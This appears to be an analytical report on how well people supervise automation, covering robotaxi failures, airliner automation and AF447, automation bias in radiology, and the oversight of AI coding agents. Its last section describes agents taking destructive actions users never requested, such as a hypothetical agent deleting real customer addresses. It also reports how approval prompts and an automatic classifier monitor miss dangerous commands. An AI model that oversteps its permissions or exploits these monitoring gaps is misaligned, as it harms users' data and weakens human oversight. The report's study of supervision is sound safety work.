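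Waymo explained the cause of such incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo designs its cars not to hold up buses, and a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, a car stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. An attentive driver would probably have understood that the bus was waiting for children.

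All 3,067 driverless cars had the faulty software. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. It fixed the software in every car between 5 and 17 November, before announcing the recall for the fault in December.

The incidents continued after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Austin ISD (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes of school buses by 20 November, five of them after Waymo's message. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The cars in some of these five incidents may not have had the correction yet, but that can't explain later incidents. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The Texas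 Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets by March 2026.

One explanation is that the recall corrected only one of several causes. It dealt with cars that stopped and then drove on, but the district's transport director said some hadn't stopped at all. Correcting the prediction software would not have prevented the January incident described earlier, in which the car drove on because a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off.

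In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2,895 cars to find out whether the recall had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents" came after the repair. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without being cited. Austin has unusually good records of these violations because the district has cameras on all 519 of its buses.

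### Are human drivers any better around school buses?

Human drivers illegally passed Austin's school buses about 8,000 times between mid-August 2025 and 10 February 2026, compared with 25 times for Waymo's cars, according to *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, an opinion piece in School Transportation News by the business author Jim Harris. Because Waymo had only about 100 of the area's 2.1 million vehicles, Harris calculates that a Waymo was 65 times as likely as an ordinary vehicle to pass a bus illegally.

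That comparison is not adjusted for mileage. NHTSA's figures of about 2,000 cars and 2 million miles a week imply that each Waymo drives about 1,000 miles a week, while an average American car drives about 230. The adjustment reduces the ratio from 65 to about 15. The ratio would fall further if we left out vehicles that rarely go near an Austin school bus, but it would rise if Harris's count of human violations is too high. The district's transport director put the total at a little over 7,000 for a whole year.

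Waymo says its cars perform better than human drivers around school buses. Testing that claim would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered, and neither side's figures include that number.

Tickets also affect fleets differently from human drivers. Only 1% of ticketed drivers in Austin reoffend, according to Harris. Waymo paid its fines on time, but its cars kept passing buses, and an assistant chief of the school district's police told The Texas Tribune that the cars "were not learning." A fine gives a human driver a reason to drive differently, but it can change how a robotaxi drives only if the company finds and corrects the fault.

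Comparing a fleet's 25 violations with one driver's record is somewhat unfair, because about 100 cars meet far more buses than one person does. But the cars run the same software, so a ticket for one should lead to a correction for all of them.

### Several cars in the same closed lane

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The next table lists the main freeway incidents in which its cars entered closed lanes or failed to respond to police. The spring incidents come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the November ones from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

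| Date in 2026 | Place | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 incident | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 incidents | The same |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 cars | Drove between cones into lanes with active roadworks |
| 5 November | Route 101 near Burlingame | 3 cars | Entered an active construction closure |
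| 6 November | Interstate 280, San Francisco | 1 car | Tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic |

After the April incidents, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them. The May incidents had an at least partly different cause, because the software either failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A human driver would probably have seen the cones and stayed out, although people also enter closed lanes by mistake.

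Elliot Slade and his fiancée were passengers in one of the cars that drove through a construction zone in May. Slade told CBS News that the car sped up despite the signs and lights, that police chased it, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. The car then left the freeway and stopped in a residential area. A driver could have slowed down and pulled over for the police.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. It resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated all of the recalled cars by 29 June. The incidents in early November showed that the problem remained, and on 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered places where people were working.

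A second recall, on 19 November, covered 4,488 cars with two generations of the software. Waymo's filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). None of the 11 caused a collision or an injury. For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways nationwide. It is still working on a permanent fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

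The June update didn't eliminate these incidents, but it may have made them rarer. Waymo added freeway service in Austin in September, so its cars may have been driving more freeway miles and passing more roadworks. The number of incidents alone therefore can't show whether each closure had become less dangerous.

Phil Koopman argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the school-bus failures, the first construction recall and a separate recall over flooded roads follow the same pattern, in which Waymo made a quick correction, kept driving and then had more incidents. In the flooding case, cars on faster roads might slow for deep water but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Koopman doubts that a company can keep its cars safe by tracking every hazard as it arises.

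His criticism is strongest for the closed lanes, because a list of planned roadworks won't include every lane a road crew closes. He also asks whether the incidents are a side effect of relying more on machine learning, but offers no evidence that they are. The repeated failures show that Waymo's tests missed important situations, though not why.

### When the traffic lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a power cut switched off traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, taking turns to cross. Waymo's cars follow the same rule, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm what their sensors detect. Waymo later said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that so many requests arrived at once that some answers came late.

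In a hypothetical fleet, ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a car's question, so together they can answer 20 a minute. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but if 300 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 15 minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. The fleet then blocks the streets even if the cars' software works as designed and the workers answer every question correctly.

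The fleet in the earlier foggy-day example had the same problem. If each car had had a driver, most drivers would have crept across by watching the other traffic. They would have been slow, and some would have crashed, but none would have had to wait for someone in another city to answer.

The fault potentially affected every Waymo in the blacked-out area. The main harm was to other traffic, which had to get around the stalled cars. Waymo suspended its service and said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions with less help. Only another large power cut will show how well that works. CBS News reports a disruption during the city's fireworks on 4 July 2026, but it had a different trigger, so it didn't test this change.

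### What Cruise's car did after the impact

The worst harm in these cases came after a car had stopped. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her, then stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

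Cruise's software mistook the collision for a side impact, and the cars were supposed to move out of traffic after a minor crash. That is sensible after a scrape, but a human driver who had just seen a woman disappear under the front of the car would almost certainly have kept it where it was and got out to look.

Crash counts leave out most of this failure. The crash, which another driver started, counts as one collision, and it would still count as one if the Cruise car had stayed still. The dragging appears only in a description of the crash or a measure of how badly someone was hurt.

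After one car dragged a woman, Cruise recalled all 950 cars with the same software so that they would stay still after a similar impact. The California DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its technology. According to the California State Assembly, the suspension covered both the permit to carry the public and the permit to test without a driver. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before the corrected software had returned to driverless service.

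Waymo's Santa Monica crash in January 2026, described earlier, had a much better outcome. According to NHTSA (2026), the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. The agency is examining what the car did after the impact as well as how it approached the school.

A driverless car can stop correctly and then start again because it no longer detects the reason for stopping. This happened in another Waymo collision, on 8 May 2026. A police officer directing traffic signalled the car to stop, and it did, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies. A human driver would probably have remembered the signal. Waymo finished updating the fleet on 6 November, which is too recent to tell whether the correction works.

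In all of these cases, stopping was easier for the software than determining whether to stay stopped. The Cruise car, the cars at school buses and the car at the police officer's junction should have stayed still, while the cars that stalled during the power cut could have driven on. A rule to stop whenever the software is unsure would prevent some of these failures and make others worse.

### The ambulance that had to turn round

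A stationary car can cause harm without a collision. After a gunman shot people in downtown Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo blocked a street as an ambulance approached, forcing it to find another route. A police officer got into the car and drove it into a parking garage within about two minutes of arriving. Emergency officials told The Texas Tribune that the delay had no significant effect on the response, but even a fatal delay would not have been included in a crash report.

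Austin has recorded 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including collisions, near misses, blocked traffic and cars that ignored police. A newspaper found fewer than two dozen automated-vehicle collisions in Austin in federal data for 2024, when the surrounding county had 15,872 crashes of all kinds. A city can therefore have many problems with robotaxis but few crashes involving them. Comparing the 230 problems with human driving would require a similar record of how often people block ambulances or ignore police.

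California has since authorized emergency officials to declare temporary restricted areas, which robotaxis must leave and may not enter, according to the state DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. This should help with cars that can still drive, but someone has to move a car that has stalled across the road.

### Can fewer injuries make up for these failures?

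By Waymo's estimate, described earlier, human drivers would have had about 840 more injury crashes than its cars did over the same 271.3 million miles. The 25 recorded bus violations in Austin and the 11 recent closed-lane incidents injured nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. Judged only by injuries so far, the cars appear to have prevented far more harm than these failures have caused.

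But 25 passes without an injury are too few to estimate the risk. If each pass had a one-in-twenty chance of injuring a child, 25 passes would still cause no injuries about 28% of the time. The real risk is probably much lower. Harris cites an estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 43.5 million times a year, and if one pass in twenty injured a child, there would be more than 2 million injuries a year. Waymo also notes that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus.

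When a Texas television station asked Waymo about its cars driving past school buses with flashing lights, the company replied that its cars injure pedestrians far less often than human drivers do. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, objects that the company is asking people to overlook an avoidable danger to children. He is right that a low average injury rate doesn't excuse a known fault. Waymo could have prevented these incidents without giving up that lower rate, because a car that waits until the bus's lights stop flashing can avoid just as many other crashes as one that drives past.

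It is less clear that Waymo should have accepted the school district's request to stop driving for about eight hours on each school day. If human drivers had driven all of those miles instead, and Waymo's figures for injury crashes in Austin are right, the rough fleet size and mileage above imply that the suspension would have caused about one extra injury crash every 15 weeks and prevented about 23 illegal passes in that time. The suspension would have reduced injuries overall only if those passes were very dangerous. This calculation leaves out how badly people are hurt and the possibility that some passengers might have taken a bus or stayed at home. It also gives no special weight to protecting children, who have no say in whether a robotaxi drives past them.

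Waymo can also correct or stop its whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. California took every driverless Waymo off its freeways with one order. After Austin installed cameras on its school buses, violations by human drivers fell from 10,000–12,000 a year to about 7,000, but the rest can't be stopped all at once.

Software updates limit how long a fault lasts only if someone notices the fault and the correction works. An update also introduced Waymo's school-bus fault, which remained in at least some cars for about two months. Waymo then had more incidents with other causes. Its freeway update reached every car in June, but the cars were entering closed lanes again by October. As a fleet grows, a fault that testing misses can cause more incidents before anyone corrects it.

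Regulators can restrict driverless cars on some types of road and allow them on others. California's ban applies only to freeways, so Waymo's cars can still drive on the surface streets where most of the evidence for their lower injury rate comes from.

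## Do aviation and medicine show the same change?

Robotaxis are only a few years old, and most people who supervise a car have no training for it. Jet airliners have had some form of autopilot since the 1950s, and airlines still put at least two trained pilots on board. Their safety record shows how accidents changed as automation grew under expert supervision, though not what happens when nobody supervises. In medicine, researchers can run controlled tests, because giving doctors wrong advice on old scans doesn't harm patients.

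### Four generations of airliner

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations by cockpit technology. The rates in the table are ten-year averages, and an accident counts as fatal if it kills or seriously injures someone.

| Generation | In service from | New technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
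| First | 1952 | Dials, gauges and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| Second | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
| Third | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| Fourth | 1988 | Computerised flight controls with envelope protection | 0.04 |

The figures for the third and fourth generations cover the decade to 2025. Those for the first and second are the last Airbus gives before those jets became too rare to measure.

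The third generation's technology mainly prevented crews who had lost track of their position from flying a working aircraft into a hill or the sea. A moving map showed where they were, and an alarm sounded if they got too close to the ground. The rate of these accidents was 87% lower than in the second generation.

In fourth-generation jets, the pilot's controls send signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. With flight-envelope protection, the computer blocks commands that would take the aircraft outside its safe limits, such as raising the nose until the wings stall and lose lift. Airbus reports that these jets have a 91% lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than third-generation jets, and that they had none in the past decade. They made well over 100 million flights in that time. At the third generation's recent rate of 0.06 per million flights, they would have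 had at least six such accidents, so luck is unlikely to explain why they had none.

The mix of accidents changed too. Over the past 20 years, the rate of fatal crashes into terrain fell by 94% and the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 72%, so the ratio of loss-of-control accidents to terrain crashes rose nearly fivefold. Loss of control is now the largest category, accounting for 32% of fatal accidents since 2005.

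Terrain warnings and envelope protection act only when danger arises, like emergency braking in a car. The clearest benefits in aviation and driving therefore come from the same kind of feature. Newer jets also have better autopilots, but these figures can't show how much the autopilots contributed.

### Better computers or better airlines?

Airlines changed their training and safety management as well as their cockpits over these decades. Training crews to share information and work as a team became standard in the 1980s. From the 1990s, airlines and regulators also looked for weaknesses in organisations instead of blaming individuals. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. The 87% drop compares averages over the whole period since 1958, so it includes the effects of all these changes.

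The recent comparison between third- and fourth-generation jets is fairer, because both flew in the same decade under similar rules. But they may not have flown for the same airlines or done the same work. The three fatal accidents that Airbus counted in 2025 all involved third-generation jets. Two were cargo aircraft, and the other was a regional jet that collided with a military helicopter, an accident that a newer cockpit might not have prevented.

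Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. Airbus classifies the Boeing 737 MAX as third-generation, although the aircraft entered service in 2017. Two of them crashed in 2018 and 2019 after new software, triggered by faulty sensor readings, repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crashes killed 346 people. Anyone studying failures introduced by automation would want to examine these crashes separately from the older generation's record.

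The analysis leaves out suicides, sabotage and accidents whose cause is still unknown. This excludes the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787 that lost engine thrust after take-off, which killed 260 people. Including it would add less than 0.01 to the fourth generation's rate, so the comparison would still hold.

Industry-wide data also show that fatal accidents have become rarer. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025. The rate fell by almost 40%, but these figures don't show which technology or training caused the decline.

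### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Envelope protection relies on sensors, so one fault can disable it together with the autopilot. This happened on 1 June 2009 to Air France flight 447, a fourth-generation Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by BEA, France's air accident investigators, reconstructs the accident.

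The captain had gone to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the aircraft's computers detected that the readings disagreed. The autopilot switched off, and the flight controls changed to a mode without stall protection.

| Time after the autopilot switched off | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | One copilot takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
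| 11 seconds | The other says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 seconds | The left-hand speed display is correct again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts to sound continuously, and the copilot adds full power but keeps raising the nose |
| About 1½ minutes | The captain returns as the warning stops, with the aircraft falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
| About 2 minutes 10 seconds | The copilot lowers the nose, and the warning starts again |
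| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea |

The original fault was fairly mild. The engines and controls worked, and the procedure was to set a known nose angle and engine power, then look for the faulty instrument. Neither copilot called for that procedure or mentioned the stall warning, which sounded continuously for 54 seconds.

The automation made the problem harder to understand. The crew got no message that the speed readings disagreed. Below 60 knots, the computers treated the readings that trigger the stall warning as invalid, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, so he could easily have concluded that he was making things worse.

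Both copilots had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous seven months, but neither had trained for it at high altitude or practised flying by hand there. They may never have had the skill they needed. The accident shows how a return to manual control can fail, but without evidence of what these pilots could do years earlier, it can't show that automation had eroded their skills.

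BEA also looked at reports from 17 similar events to see whether another crew would have reacted in the same way. Crews had rarely used the procedure, and many had noticed a stall warning but thought it inconsistent with the rest of the situation. Those crews came through despite the confusion. Some had first concentrated on nose angle and engine power, which suggests that a crew can survive without a full diagnosis if it keeps the aircraft stable.

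In 2023 a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over the crash, but an appeal court convicted both in May 2026. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Both companies say they will appeal, according to AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). An earlier AP investigation found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002. The first aircraft received a replacement model on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash.

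### Which flying skills fade?

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. They flew with the automation on, then with parts of it off, while a second pilot carried out their instructions but gave no advice.

The 16 pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. As they descended towards the airport, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds on autopilot and 15% when flying by hand without computer guidance. The difference was not statistically significant. Yet only two of the pilots said they ever practised flying by hand without that guidance.

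The pilots did much worse when they had to keep track of the flight themselves. Without the navigation computer, only one pilot finished the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Most could still operate the old navigation equipment, but they had trouble checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next.

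The researchers also recreated a fault like the one on flight 447 by making every airspeed display wrong. All 16 pilots noticed a problem and 15 diagnosed it, but 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. Half resolved the problem after at most two warnings, and the rest had four to 13. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, which the copilot of flight 447 had not done, but only five added power.

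These results suggest that the skills most likely to fade are the ones a person needs when taking over from automation. Holding an aircraft level is of limited use to a pilot who doesn't know where it is or which instrument to believe. But the team tested each pilot only once, so it could not measure any decline. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that gives better evidence of forgetting. Researchers trained pilots, then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots' physical control held up well, but their memory for procedures and awareness of position got much worse.

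Attention may explain some of the difference between pilots. They reported thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand without guidance. Pilots whose minds wandered more had more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (a correlation of 0.76) and made more navigation errors (0.56). Casner's team thinks that pilots who stop following what the computer does may lose the ability to do it themselves. But the study had 16 pilots and no before-and-after measurement, so it is equally possible that weaker pilots find it harder to concentrate.

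Whether more practice helps seems to depend on the kind of practice. In the experiment, pilots who said their airline's regular training included puzzling instrument readings handled the three instrument failures no better than other pilots. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures, which doesn't prepare pilots for an unfamiliar one.

### Giving radiologists the wrong answer

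A radiologist reading a stored scan has no approaching hillside or junction to react to, so slow reactions can't explain why she accepts a wrong answer from AI. In the best-known test, from 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI system. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the researchers had simulated the system. Its first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

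| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts got fewer than half of their ratings right when the advice was wrong. The table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of each drop may be due to correct advice improving the ratings. An error rate of 12 in 40 is probably far higher than a hospital would accept. Readers might become suspicious of such a poor system, or they might check a better one even less, so the effect in a clinic could be larger or smaller.

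*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a later experiment, includes the missing comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked a harmless feature as a possible aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers correctly rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they could see the AI's mark. The rate fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

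The two studies found similar results for beginners but different results for experts. One possible reason is that a mark on an artery gives an expert something specific to examine and reject, while a rating for a whole mammogram doesn't. The aneurysm study was also small, with 30 such readings in each group, so it could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

Wrong AI advice has misled doctors in other specialties as well. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound staff, reports that clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved overall performance but misled readers on hard cases. According to the review, nobody has yet run a comparable test during live ultrasound scanning.

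People who change an answer after seeing AI output may not be trusting it blindly. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their mammogram ratings after using AI. Some said the output helped them notice something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When trainees changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason, which is more worrying because they became surer without finding anything new in the image.

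Researchers can separate copied AI errors from ordinary mistakes by looking at which wrong answer a person reading a scan gives. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging trainees, counts a response as automation bias only if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. A trainee who gives a different wrong answer may have had a difficult scan.

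These experiments differ greatly from screening in a clinic. For example, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of cancer and healthy scans, a far higher share of cancers than in real screening, and no patient's treatment depended on the readers' answers.

### When doctors lose the AI they are used to

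Tests that give doctors wrong AI advice measure how they perform while using AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without AI after their centres had introduced it. They used records from four Polish colonoscopy centres that had begun using AI to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI.

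The drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is large for such a short period. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain it. They may have become used to waiting for the computer to highlight a growth and searched less carefully when it was off. This would be a change of habit more than a loss of skill, and might be easier to reverse.

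However, the study was observational. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and it had no comparison group of similar centres that never adopted the system. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. A randomised trial that tested the same doctors without AI before, during and after a period of regular use would resolve much of this uncertainty.

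### Fewer radiologists per scan

Many European countries have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, tested whether AI could replace some of that work. The software scored each scan for risk. One radiologist then read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan without AI.

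| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI reduced the number of human readings by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings are the best test of safety, because they include the ones that readers missed. In the final results, published in 2026, their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening was no worse by the trial's chosen standard, but not that it prevented these cancers. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed the women who had them.

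MASAI is encouraging evidence for removing one of two human checks, at least with this software in Sweden. Its result is consistent with the wrong-advice experiments, which measured how readers respond to an AI's errors. The trial measured the combined effect of the AI's errors and its help, and the help can outweigh the harm.

At least one radiologist still read every scan in MASAI, so the trial didn't test AI by itself. Dembrower and colleagues (2020) used past Swedish scans to simulate letting AI clear some scans without a radiologist. If AI had cleared the 60% of scans with the lowest risk scores, it would have missed none of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If it had cleared 80%, it would have missed 2.6% of them. The simulation couldn't measure the consequences of those misses, because it takes years to learn whether a later diagnosis makes a woman's treatment harder.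 Missing a slow-growing tumour that radiologists find at the next screening is much less serious than missing an aggressive one that causes symptoms before then.

### Time, training and a second opinion

Four working conditions help explain why supervision can succeed in one field and fail in another.

| | Level 2 driver | Airline crew | Mammogram reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | An ordinary driving licence | Training for the aircraft type and regular simulator checks | Specialist medical training |
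| Time to react | Often a few seconds | Seconds near the ground, sometimes minutes at altitude | Enough to look again |
| Second person | Usually none | Another pilot | Often another radiologist |
| When mistakes come to light | At once if there is a crash, otherwise perhaps never | After an accident or a reported incident | Sometimes months or years later |

Training and time both help, but neither is enough. The crew of flight 447 had more than four minutes, but they lost control of the aircraft in the first. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study faced no immediate hazard and still accepted many wrong ratings. Extra time helps only if the supervisor has some reason to doubt the machine's output.

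A second person can supply that doubt if she doesn't depend on the same information. The copilots of flight 447 both lost reliable airspeed readings because their displays relied on the same type of probe. Two radiologists who see the same false mark can make the same mistake. A hospital could reduce this risk by having one of them record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer, though the AI would then save less time.

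The three jobs differ most clearly in feedback. Airlines record their flights in detail, and investigators publish what they learn, but even this system didn't correct a known weakness in time for flight 447. BEA found that nobody had picked up on crews' repeated failure to use the airspeed procedure. In breast screening, a radiologist may hear within weeks that a woman she recalled was healthy, but a cancer she missed may not appear until the next screening. MASAI's researchers had to follow the women for two years to count the cancers missed at the first reading.

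## What happens when people supervise AI agents less closely?

A radiologist judges one scan at a time, but a programmer who uses an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of small actions in an afternoon, or may look only at the finished work. Most of the evidence comes from software engineering because programmers adopted agents earlier than people in most other professions, and the companies that sell the agents can record what users approve. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of about a million actions sampled from agents that other companies had built on Claude models.

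### One coding task, four arrangements

Ben, a hypothetical programmer, runs the website of a small online shop. He wants a page where customers can change their address, and the AI he uses makes three mistakes. The first version of the page won't load. The second loads but drops the leading zero from postcodes such as 02139. Then, while clearing its test data, the AI deletes a table of real customer addresses.

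If the AI only suggests code, Ben pastes it in himself. He finds the first mistake when he tries the page and may spot the second as he reads. The deletion can't happen unless he runs the command.

If the AI asks before each action, it can edit files and run commands only after Ben clicks to approve. The deletion might be the sixtieth request of the afternoon, but he can still prevent it if he reads the request.

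If the agent reports at the end, Ben goes to a meeting and comes back to a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the shared program. The agent has tested the page and fixed the loading problem, and a reviewer may notice the missing zeros. But the addresses have already gone, and the pull request may not show this because it lists code changes rather than everything the agent did.

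If the AI runs unattended, it merges its own changes and publishes them to the live site. Automatic tests would block a page that won't load, but none of them check postcodes.

| Arrangement | When Ben can catch the missing zeros | When he can catch the deletion | What can change before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | While reading the code | Before it happens | Nothing |
| Asks before each action | While approving the edit, or in review | Before it happens | Nothing |
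| Reports at the end | In review | Afterwards | Anything the agent can reach, for hours |
| Runs unattended | When parcels go astray | When customers complain | Anything the agent can reach, until someone notices |

When Ben moves from the second arrangement to the third, he loses his only chance to prevent a harmful action. He loses little protection against bad code, because he can read it just as well at the end. The agent can run for many hours before then. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests.

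### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users before running most commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users were careless, because someone who reads every request will still approve 97% of them if 97% are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude proposed, so they do push back on some things, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

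Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who did a coding task without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, a decline like the one Mackworth found in his dial-watchers.

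Anthropic ran the same commands through an automatic check, a separate AI model that blocks actions it classifies as risky. The check blocked 937 of them (89%) and missed 116. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the check caught, but only six (5%) of those it missed. Six is a small number, but the difference suggests that the testers and the check tend to miss the same commands, as Ana and the fog car did. Adding the testers to the check would have reduced the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110.

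These testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own at stake. A programmer whose customers' data was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also ran the study to support a product change, and the planted commands may have been easier for software to recognise than real mistakes. In Anthropic's earlier test of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had asked for, the automatic check missed 17%. The company called the check a big improvement for people who had turned all requests off, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

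The company's data from real use are harder to interpret. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users choose their own mode, and they may choose a different one for risky work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the systems flagged in each mode. Comparing the mix of crashes without knowing the miles driven has the same problem.

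Many users had already stopped answering approval requests. By June 2026, nearly half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests turned off. A company that requires approval for every action may therefore have many programmers working under the third or fourth arrangement instead. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user.

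### Less checking or better-timed checking?

People who have used Claude Code for longer give it more freedom. Anthropic's autonomy study found that users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 5% for people with around ten sessions.

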